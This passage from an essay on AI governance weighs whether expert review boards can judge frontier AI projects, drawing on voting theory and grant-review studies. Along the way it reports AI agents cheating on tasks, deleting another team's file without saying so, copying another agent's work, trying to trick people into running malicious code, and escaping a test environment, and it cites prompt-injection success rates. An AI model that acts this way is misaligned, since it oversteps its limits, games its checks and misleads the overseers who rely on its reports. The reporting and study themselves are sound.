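The newest behavioural comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat at ordinary work. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

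Cheating here means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, and the four open-weight models had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. The estimates are rough (Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%), but errors of that size couldn't close the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

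Scores vary widely between models from the same company, so these figures don't measure a company's competence. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, a range that includes the worst result and some fairly good ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. The order also changes with the hazard. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% against two Gemini 4 models, which were among the most resistant, and 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

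The amount of cheating a test finds also depends on how tempting the test makes it. CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, plants files that lead to a ready-made answer and does not expressly forbid the model to use them. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported September rates from 48.2% for an earlier version of OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. One Anthropic model cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of tasks such as writing reports. By October the range was wider. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the cheating. Part of the difference between developers may therefore be easy to remove, which favors a floor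 rule.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank concerned with large-scale risks, assesses developers' precautions. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

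| Developer | Cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios | Cheating in CheatBench, autumn 2026 | Overall safety index result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | 11% (Opus 5.5) | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 48.2% (earlier Astra) | 2.28 |
| Google | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% | Fail |

The levels in the two cheating columns are not comparable, but xAI does badly in both. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports the highest cheating rates for xAI's Grok 4 and the lowest for Claude models. It traces part of the problem to reasoning training, which rewards a model for correct results on practice tasks. All the leaders train their models in roughly this way, so their faults are less independent than the model of separate draws assumes, and the chance that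 one of ten projects stands far below the rest is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

The index gives some support to premises 1 and 2, since the three companies with the most capable models also have the three best grades. But it partly measures openness. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral said the framework did not suit its way of developing models. The grades also come from a committee of distinguished experts, the kind of body whose judgement is in question. The institute publishes only the average of the seven experts' grades, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

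Some of the findings need little judgement, though. The graders saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. Three companies received a C+ in risk assessment and four failed, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. A board would not need exceptional ability to ask for a safety team and a written plan. Even the leading companies had such gaps. OpenAI's executives could override its internal safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

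So Yudkowsky's condition very probably holds if the field has nine or ten leading projects. With only three, it is doubtful for technical knowledge and more plausible for ordinary safeguards. In practice, however, a board in any one country could compel only one of the three companies that failed, because they are American, Chinese and French.

### Checking a solution and finding one

A board could help a project more able than itself if it can recognise a bad answer, even if it can't produce a good one. Under Premise 3, a board is useful only where it knows more than the project, which leaves out this case.

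In arithmetic, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes a few seconds. Yudkowsky asks why a committee that could not solve AI would solve the problem of its safety. The obvious reply is that the committee would only have to look for flaws in the project's solution.

Safety is mostly unlike multiplication, because a single bad result can show that a system is unsafe, but no number of good results proves that it is safe. Gray Swan's figures for misuse show how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts. On a test of whether attackers can get help with biological weapons, the probability that safeguards failed within one attempt was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, so a board that tested each model once would nearly always see it pass. If ten attempts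 were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 25% for Astra and 47% for Neon. Real attackers learn from failure, so their chances could be better than that.

Yudkowsky sharpened the objection by considering which rules an inspector could verify. Guidelines for nanotechnology at the time recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. He thought an inspector could check a design for this fairly easily, and could check an AI's goal system for certain structures with more difficulty. But he saw no way to check whether the programmers had fooled themselves while explaining their values to the AI. He concluded that no law could both be verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI.

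This argument is persuasive against anyone who wants a guarantee, but a floor rule only has to stop some dangerous systems that would otherwise go ahead. Yudkowsky himself accepted that lists of design features, test problems and performance measures could be valuable aids to judgement. He objected to making them the only aid, and preferred informal pressure from people free to judge a project as a whole.

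A board that can read an AI model's logs can catch what a more talented team has missed or chosen to ignore. Infobae describes a Claude model that had failed seven times to design a protein. It found a file of another agent's designs, wrote that copying them would be wrong, and then opened the file. Someone who saw only the finished protein might have missed the cheating, but it was plain in the log.

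Even so, reading logs is not foolproof. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. It therefore builds known loopholes into its tasks, so that a program can detect automatically when an agent uses one. This makes checking much easier than solving, but only for the loopholes someone planted. Mazeika told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to hide from their monitors, a worse possibility that does not arise when checking arithmetic.

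Checking therefore has a real advantage for specific faults that a test can provoke, but a much weaker one for the question Yudkowsky cared about most, whether a system will remain safe once it is far more capable than anything tested. A board would need something close to its own solution to that problem to know what to look for. Single scores do not replace that knowledge. For instance, the new index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, but not what an agent does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

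### Evidence from several rivals

A project's staff know their own failures in detail but learn about their rivals' failures mostly from the news. A board that examines all the projects can notice when the same thing has gone wrong in two of them.

The UK AI Security Institute provided an example in August 2026. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in its tests, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, 2026). The same behaviour from two competitors suggests a problem with the technology rather than a quirk of one company's training, and Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, treated it as part of a growing problem of control.

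The case for pooling reports is stronger when faults are rare. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of noticing some fault in a given year, and the chances are independent, a board that hears from all five has a 67% chance of learning about it. The Hugging Face incident in July is an example of how a fault becomes known without such a board. According to Faisal, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment that should have been offline, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part.

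But none of this requires a power to block projects, and the UK institute has no such power. A board that can punish a company may even learn less, because engineers are more candid with people who cannot stop their project. When disclosure is voluntary, companies can also decline to share information, as the four that ignored the safety index survey did. A legislature could address that by requiring companies to report incidents, without giving anybody a veto. Pooling evidence is a good reason to have a shared body of experts, but only a modest reason to let it block projects.

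### Members who need not ship a product

The 2001 argument compares how much the two sides know but mostly leaves out their incentives. A researcher may see a danger clearly and still work for a company that loses money every week it waits. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most capable team cuts its precautions for fear of being overtaken. Board members are not competing in the race, so they don't have this reason to cut precautions.

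The safety index graders found that, under this pressure, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger levels. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. A company that knows exactly where the danger lies may still fail to act, and in that case a less knowledgeable board could make the better decision. But Anthropic's delay in November shows that companies can hold back voluntarily for at least six weeks.

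Having no product to sell does not make people neutral, however. Experts who know enough to judge frontier AI often have worked for the leading companies, hold their shares or hope for their grants. Such ties are hard to avoid. Faisal notes that Gray Swan, for example, pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

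A fully independent member, who gains nothing from a release, also loses nothing by wrongly stopping a good or safe project. The public will blame the board for a disaster it allowed, but may never hear of a cure or a safety technique it delayed. The board therefore has an incentive to refuse too much, whereas the developer has an incentive to approve too much. A floor rule limits excessive refusals if the minimum is clear in advance, because the board then has to point to what a project failed to do.

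## How the voting rule decides which mistakes a board makes

A board can go wrong by letting a bad or dangerous project go ahead (a wrong approval) or by stopping a good or safe one (a wrong refusal). How often it makes each mistake depends on its members' ability and on how many of them have to agree to approve a project. If one vote is enough, the board will rarely stop a good project but will often let a bad one through. If every member has to agree, the reverse is true.

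The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out this trade-off for organisations that choose between investments, and their model fits a review board with little change. (Statisticians call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but papers on committees disagree about which is which.)

### How many votes to require

The board has n members and approves a project if at least k of them vote for it. Each member votes for a good project with probability p₁ and for a bad one with a lower probability, p₂, and nobody's vote depends on anyone else's. The board then approves a good project with probability

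h₁ = Σ C(n, j) p₁^j (1 − p₁)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n, so each term is the chance of exactly j votes in favour. Replacing p₁ with p₂ gives h₂, the chance that the board approves a bad project. The best k maximises h₁ − βh₂.

β is the total harm from approving every bad project, divided by the total benefit from approving every good one. At β = 1, approving everything would do as much harm as good. If good and bad projects are equally common and the harm from a bad one is 100 times the benefit from a good one, β is 100. It is also 100 if bad projects are a tenth as common as good ones and the harm from each is 1,000 times the benefit.

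Suppose that a board has five members, and that each votes for 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| Votes needed | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Best rule when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83% | 0.014 to 0.08 |
| 2 | 97% | 47% | 0.08 to 0.43 |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 0.43 to 2.3 |
| 4 | 53% | 3% | 2.3 to 13 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.24% | 13 to 69 |

The last column is based on how each vote changes the odds that the project is good. A vote in favour multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a vote against divides them by the same amount. A three-to-two vote in favour therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3, the same as a single vote in favour, while a unanimous vote in favour multiplies them by (7/3)^5, or about 69. The board should approve a project if this multiplier is higher than β, so a simple majority is best at β = 1.

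At β = 100, a five-member board does worse than refusing every project even if it requires a unanimous vote, because (7/3)^5 is about 69, which is less than 100. Sah and Stiglitz excluded this case by assuming that some voting rule always makes the board worth having. A six-member board that required unanimity would do better than refusing everything, since (7/3)^6 is about 161, but it would approve only 12% of good projects.

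A larger board can do much better. Only the margin between votes for and against matters here, so a board of 20 also needs a margin of six, or 13 votes to 7. It would approve 77% of good projects and 0.13% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz found that when members are equally prone to both mistakes, the best k rises by about one for every two members added, so the share of votes required gets closer to a simple majority as the board grows. More accurate members have a similar effect. If each member of the five-person board were right 90% of the time, four votes would be enough at β = 100, and the board would approve 92% of good projects. Both the best voting rule and the number of good projects approved therefore depend heavily on how accurately scientists judge frontier work.

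The right voting rule also depends on β, and people will dispute its value. In the collider case, Posner's figures give an expected loss of $500 million and a gain of $400 million, so β is 1.25 and the five-member board should require three votes. With CERN's upper bound for the probability of disaster, β falls to 0.025 and one vote is enough. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will likewise have trouble agreeing on a voting rule.

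### When any developer can go ahead alone

Without a review board, each developer decides for itself, so a dangerous step happens as soon as one developer thinks it is a good idea, as in the one-vote case. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two independent firms, either of which may take up a project the other has rejected, with a hierarchy in which two offices must both approve a project. If each firm or office again accepts 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the two firms between them accept 91% of good projects and 51% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 49% and 9%.

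Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor independent firms were more plausible. That seems right for most products, where a failure mainly hurts the company that made it. In a weakest-link case, where one project's failure is enough to harm everyone, β is much higher and the extra wrong approvals do far more harm.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described the problem in more general terms. Suppose that N people could each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The step has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of them acts is

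P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

With V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 40% in a group of three and 82% in a group of ten. Three and ten are also the strict and generous counts of AI developers at or near the frontier.

The unilateralist's curse affects people who all want the same thing and differ only in their estimates, so it doesn't require anyone to be selfish or reckless. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, teams cut their precautions only when there was some enmity between them. Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

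*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI between two players. In the model, a player that believes it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to deploy early as the potential harm from a disaster grows, because it wants to deploy before the rival does. The players most worried about catastrophe may therefore race the hardest.

### Remedies for the curse

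The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues discuss is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But this takes time, the evidence may be dangerous to spread, and well-informed people often still disagree.

Another option is for each person to discount their own optimism. Someone about to act alone should ask what the step is probably worth, given that everyone else has looked at it and said no. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate of the step's value is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how people can learn from each other's inaction without talking. Learning from inaction is harder in AI, because a rival that has not built something may be unable to.

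Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since tall people are not especially optimistic. A majority vote is better, and with five people it does almost as well as someone who knew the true value.

This is the strongest argument for a board that can refuse projects, because it does not require the board to know more than anyone else. Five developers who judge as well as the five board members in the table would let 83% of bad projects go ahead if each were free to act alone, and 16% if they voted. The board helps here even though everyone is equally competent, which contradicts Yudkowsky's third premise, that a board helps only where a leading project is less competent than the board. The argument applies only to steps that several developers could take, such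 as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but those are the steps a single careful company cannot prevent.

Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote may be skewed if only those able to take an action can vote on it, because anyone who decided the technology was a bad idea, and so never developed it, has no say. A board drawn only from the leading AI companies would have this fault, which is a reason to include scientists from outside them.

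The unilateralist's curse can recur among national boards, even when each board decides by majority. Suppose three countries each have a five-member board, and a developer can move to whichever country approves its project. Each board alone would approve a bad project 16% of the time, but at least one of the three would approve it 41% of the time.

### Vetoes have the same problem

The curse also works in reverse. If any one of several people can block a step, the most pessimistic person decides, and good steps are blocked too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. With the same errors as before and a step worth +1, each of five people would wrongly object 16% of the time, and at least one would do so 58% of the time. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) reaches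 a similar conclusion about organisations whose members want different things. When decisions must be unanimous, the organisation behaves roughly as if its most cautious member were in charge. The curse is therefore a reason to decide together, but not to give every member a veto.

Not every new idea needs a vote, either. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions usually keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch side effects. He argues that the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He expected future AI, but not the AI of 2016, to involve all three.

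Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a further objection, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. A forum post titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. The historical record is also weak evidence about AI, because none of those individuals could have harmed everyone.

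### Why venture capitalists let one partner decide

Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, often choose the one-vote rule. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest in the United States, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% of the firms let a single enthusiastic partner go ahead whatever the others thought. Another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed it. The share that relied on a single partner fell to 20% for the next stage and was lower still for mature startups. Many of the firms were the same across stages, so the change has more to do with the type of investment than the type of firm.

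The distribution of returns explains this. In the data of Malenko and colleagues, at least three-quarters of seed investments returned nothing, but the top 1% returned at least 125 times the money invested, compared with 20 times in later rounds. At the seed stage, a fund loses little by missing a few modest successes, but it loses most of what it could have earned if it misses the next Google.

Majority voting tends to miss such companies. In the model, a startup's value is the sum of many characteristics, such as its technology, its market and its managers, and each partner can judge only one of them. If the characteristics follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, a startup with a huge total nearly always has one huge characteristic and is mediocre in the rest. Mathematicians call this the catastrophe principle. One partner sees something extraordinary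 but the others don't, so the majority turns the startup down. If the distribution is thin-tailed, like the normal distribution, an outstanding startup is usually good in many ways at once, so most of the partners will notice.

Malenko and colleagues also worked through an example with five partners and 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost is 55.7% if one partner's support is enough, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. They assumed that the partners' opinions are independent, which exaggerates the difference.

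The rule also depends on partners wanting the same thing. If partners gain personally from getting their own projects funded, they will push bad ones, and majority rule may be better. *Catching outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues), the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, keeps the main conclusion and adds that the firms said they use the rule to find outliers.

*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) tests the idea on the records of a US startup accelerator, a programme that invests in startups and trains their founders. The accelerator chose startups by their average score from the judges. Fitzgerald and Ray compared 48 startups that got in this way with 63 that would have got in if the accelerator had used each startup's highest score instead. The startups chosen by average score were less likely to go out of business,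 and there was some evidence that those with high top scores produced more very large successes. Both results fit the theory, though the samples are small and come from one firm.

### One objection or one supporter

A venture fund can lose only the money it invested, but the harm from a dangerous AI project has no such limit. If the possible harms are heavy-tailed, the catastrophe principle applies to losses instead of gains, and a disaster will usually come from one terrible flaw in a project that otherwise looks fine. The biologist on the board may see that a model can help make a virus, while the other four members, who know about software or law, see nothing wrong. Under majority rule, they outvote the biologist. One well-founded objection should therefore be enough to stop such a project, much as one partner's enthusiasm is enough to start a seed investment.

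Just as partners may push pet projects, board members may push pet worries or object because they dislike a company. A board could limit this by requiring a member who objects to name the flaw and the test that would show the developer had fixed it.

AI may also have a heavy tail of benefits. A new method that could make AI far safer might look odd to most experts at first, and under a uniform rule, where a method has to win a majority vote, the board would probably reject it. A floor rule deals with both tails fairly well, because any developer can back an unusual method on its own judgement, as a single partner does, but the resulting system still has to pass the board's minimum.

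### Judges who make the same mistakes

All the calculations for boards so far assume that members make mistakes independently. So does the best-known argument for trusting committees, the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each member is also right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the board grows, with a probability that approaches 100%. When members are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time on a board of five and 95% on a board of 15.

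Secret ballots do not make votes independent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or used the same methods. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of being right on 80% of questions, but only a 30% chance on the other 20%, which are misleading. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only 79% of the time. A very large board is right 80% of the time, because it gets every misleading question wrong.

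Senior scientists in one field are likely to make the same mistakes, since they trained in similar departments and read the same journals. Yudkowsky made this kind of complaint about 2001. If nearly everyone found Asimov-style laws plausible, a board of 50 would have been no better than a board of five.

Correlated errors are easier to measure in AI models than in people, because a researcher can put the same question to dozens of models. Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models for *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The models had to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions, and Li and Hai knew the right answer in each case.

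Li and Hai represent shared errors with a correlation ρ, where 0 means that members err independently and 1 means that they always err together. If each member is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority falls as the committee grows, but never below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. At that level, if each model is wrong 20% of the time, even an infinitely large committee is wrong about 14% of the time. Asking the same model several times was nearly useless, because it mostly repeated its mistakes. Choosing models from different families may not help much either. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases.

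Correlation is especially damaging to unanimity. In Li and Hai's model with ρ = 0.6, the five-member board in the table would unanimously approve about 7.6% of bad projects and 41% of good ones, compared with 0.24% and 17% if its members erred independently. A good project would be only about 5 times as likely as a bad one to win unanimous approval, compared with 69 times for independent members. If members' errors are more closely correlated on bad projects than on good ones, unanimous approval can even count against a project.

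Li and Hai then tested whether a better voting threshold would help. They gave the two kinds of mistake different costs, chose thresholds using half of the questions and measured the losses on the other half. Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit the costs, while assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50, and allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Allowing for correlation changed the best threshold in 41% of cases, but most of the gain came from taking the costs into account. Their equivalent of β went no higher than 4, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters.

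At higher values of β, a shared blind spot can make the voting rule irrelevant. Suppose one bad project in ten looks exactly like a good one to everybody with a certain training. However many of them approve a project, that result is at most ten times as likely for a good project as for a bad one. At β = 100, a board made up of such people should therefore refuse every project, even one that 13 of 20 members approve. A 21st member with different training might see the flaw, but the others could still outvote her unless one objection is enough to stop the project.

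## How well senior scientists judge frontier research

The voting tables in the previous section mostly use a 70% chance that each board member is right about a project. Nobody knows the true figure for AI, because no board of senior scientists has ruled on enough AI projects to measure its error rate. The closest evidence comes from research funding, where panels of scientists have scored proposals for decades. Other researchers have checked whether the panellists agree with each other and whether the projects they rate highly turn out well.

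### Whether reviewers agree

Agreement among experts is easier to measure than their accuracy. If experts give the same proposal very different scores, some of them must be wrong, but experts who agree may share a mistake.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability in a data set of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. It used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. For a single review, the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.29, so most of the variation came from the reviewers or chance. Averaging all the reviews of an application, typically three to five, raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65, still below the usual standard of 0.75 for good reliability. To reach that standard, the Norwegian Cancer Society would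 need eight reviewers per application, and the Foundation Dam, another of the funders, would need 14.

These figures can be roughly translated into a chance of being right. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, and that an application's true quality is the average score it would get from an endless supply of similar reviewers. A reviewer whose reliability is r then puts an application on the correct side of the middle with probability

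1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π.

This gives 64% to 68% for a single Norwegian reviewer and 75% to 80% for the averaged scores, so 70% was slightly too high for an individual. The overestimate is larger if reviewers make the same mistakes, because this definition of quality treats a mistake that everyone makes as the truth.

Better-qualified reviewers may not agree more closely. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked subject experts disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement, although they had expected the experts to disagree less. The proportion of young reviewers made no clear difference. A funder could not solve the problem by dropping its harshest judges either, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

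Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, found even less agreement. Between them, 43 reviewers scored 25 applications that NIH had funded, some only after revision. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications.

Discussion does not reliably improve reviewers' judgments. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes two randomly formed panels that scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after their meetings agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' scores from before. In other, NIH-style panels, discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels. A board that reaches unanimity may therefore be no more accurate than one that remains divided.

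Luck has a large effect on who gets funded. In an Australian competition, 620 of 2,705 applications won grants. According to the reanalysis that Wang cites, 59% of those winners would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and only 9% of all applicants would have won every time.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* is one exception. It reports high agreement among the experts who scored proposals for a large European fellowship programme, both in their separate assessments and after they met. It suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If nearly every proposal gets a high mark, the marks will be close together even if the experts would struggle to rank the proposals.

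### Whether scores predict results

The most discouraging result concerns whether panels pick winners on average, which they could do even if their members disagreed a good deal. Wang reports on 6,873 grants that the US heart and lung institute, part of NIH, funded over thirty years. The panels' rankings separated the grants that led to a highly cited paper from those that did not with an "area under the curve" of 0.52. If someone picked one grant of each kind at random, the more successful one would have the better ranking 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

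Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, reached a more favourable conclusion from more than 130,000 NIH grants. A review score that was worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications, even after they adjusted for the applicant's track record. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a study of so many grants can detect a tendency that is real on average but too weak to help much in choosing between two applications.

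In *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed only the grants in Li and Agha's data that had scored in the top 20%, since NIH can now afford to fund little else. They concluded that within this group the scores did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. When the 2009 US stimulus law gave the heart and lung institute extra money, the institute funded 165 projects that had missed the cut-off, along with 458 that had met it. Wang notes that the two groups had about the same citation impact per dollar.

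All these studies are limited because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved. A study of funded grants can't show whether panels are good at rejecting hopeless proposals.

Wang got around this by using papers instead of grants. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, publishes reviewers' scores for the papers it rejects, many of which appear elsewhere and collect citations. Using 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024, Wang compared two ways the conference could have chosen extra papers to accept, by highest average score or by lottery. If it had accepted 10% more papers, the mean citation rank of the added papers would have been 6.6 percentile points higher using scores than using a lottery. With 1% more, the gain would have been 10.7 points. Reviewers of AI research can therefore predict to some extent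 which papers will be cited more, although a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan, and Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the papers.

In the same data, papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did were cited about as often as papers chosen by lottery, which casts some doubt on the judgment of lone enthusiasts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the practice of venture capital firms that let a single partner approve an investment. Those firms depend on a few enormous successes, while Wang measured average citations, which could stay the same even if lone supporters were unusually good at spotting the rare breakthrough.

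### Whether panels penalise novelty and risk

The best evidence on novelty is an experiment at a leading US medical school. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) recruited 142 of the school's researchers to score 150 proposals on a hormone-related disease. They assigned proposals to reviewers at random, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and kept reviewers and applicants anonymous to each other. They measured novelty by counting the combinations of each proposal's standard keywords that had never appeared in a database of over 22 million medical publications.

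Each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of this penalty. It can't be explained by novel proposals going to harsher reviewers, because reviewers were assigned at random. Boudreau and colleagues also tried to adjust for differences in quality, but they had no project results to show whether the reviewers were wrong.

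Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 rounds of NIH funding to see which grants the agency renewed. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each of four measures of risk.

| What made a grant risky | Fall in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 |
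| Its results were extreme, either hits or failures | 9.5 |
| The scientist had moved away from earlier work | 6.9 |
| It stood apart from what others in the field were doing | 4.0 |

Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that caution with public money may be reasonable. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that the panels were too cautious. Novel grants were renewed more often than others, which Azoulay and Greenblatt take as a sign that novelty and risk are different. So the penalty in the medical school experiment may not hold everywhere, though a scientist asking for a renewal has already won over one panel and has results to show.

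Reviewers are also harder on work they know well. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) examined 725 biomedical applications, each scored by two reviewers who also rated their own expertise. Reviewers with more expertise gave worse scores. Gallo and colleagues think the most likely reason is that experts find more weaknesses.

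Members' knowledge of a method's faults could be an advantage for a review board, since finding weaknesses is much of its job. It would be a drawback if the board also had to choose one method for everyone. Members would tend to mark down an unfamiliar method because it was new and a familiar one because they knew its faults, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### Whether eminence holds a field back

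Yudkowsky objected in particular to "elderly but distinguished" scientists. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a related idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their small fields with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published much less in the field, and scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Many of these outsiders were new to the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure who is still alive.

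This doesn't show that the stars had bad judgement. A field can organise itself around one person's ideas because they are good, and the newcomers may have built on them. Still, few of the stars had formal control over journals or grants when they died, so their presence alone seems to have kept people away. A board of such people with power over every project could discourage outsiders more, especially if it prescribed a method. A board that only set a minimum standard would discourage them less, because they wouldn't have to convince its members that a new approach was the best one.

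### What senior AI researchers expected

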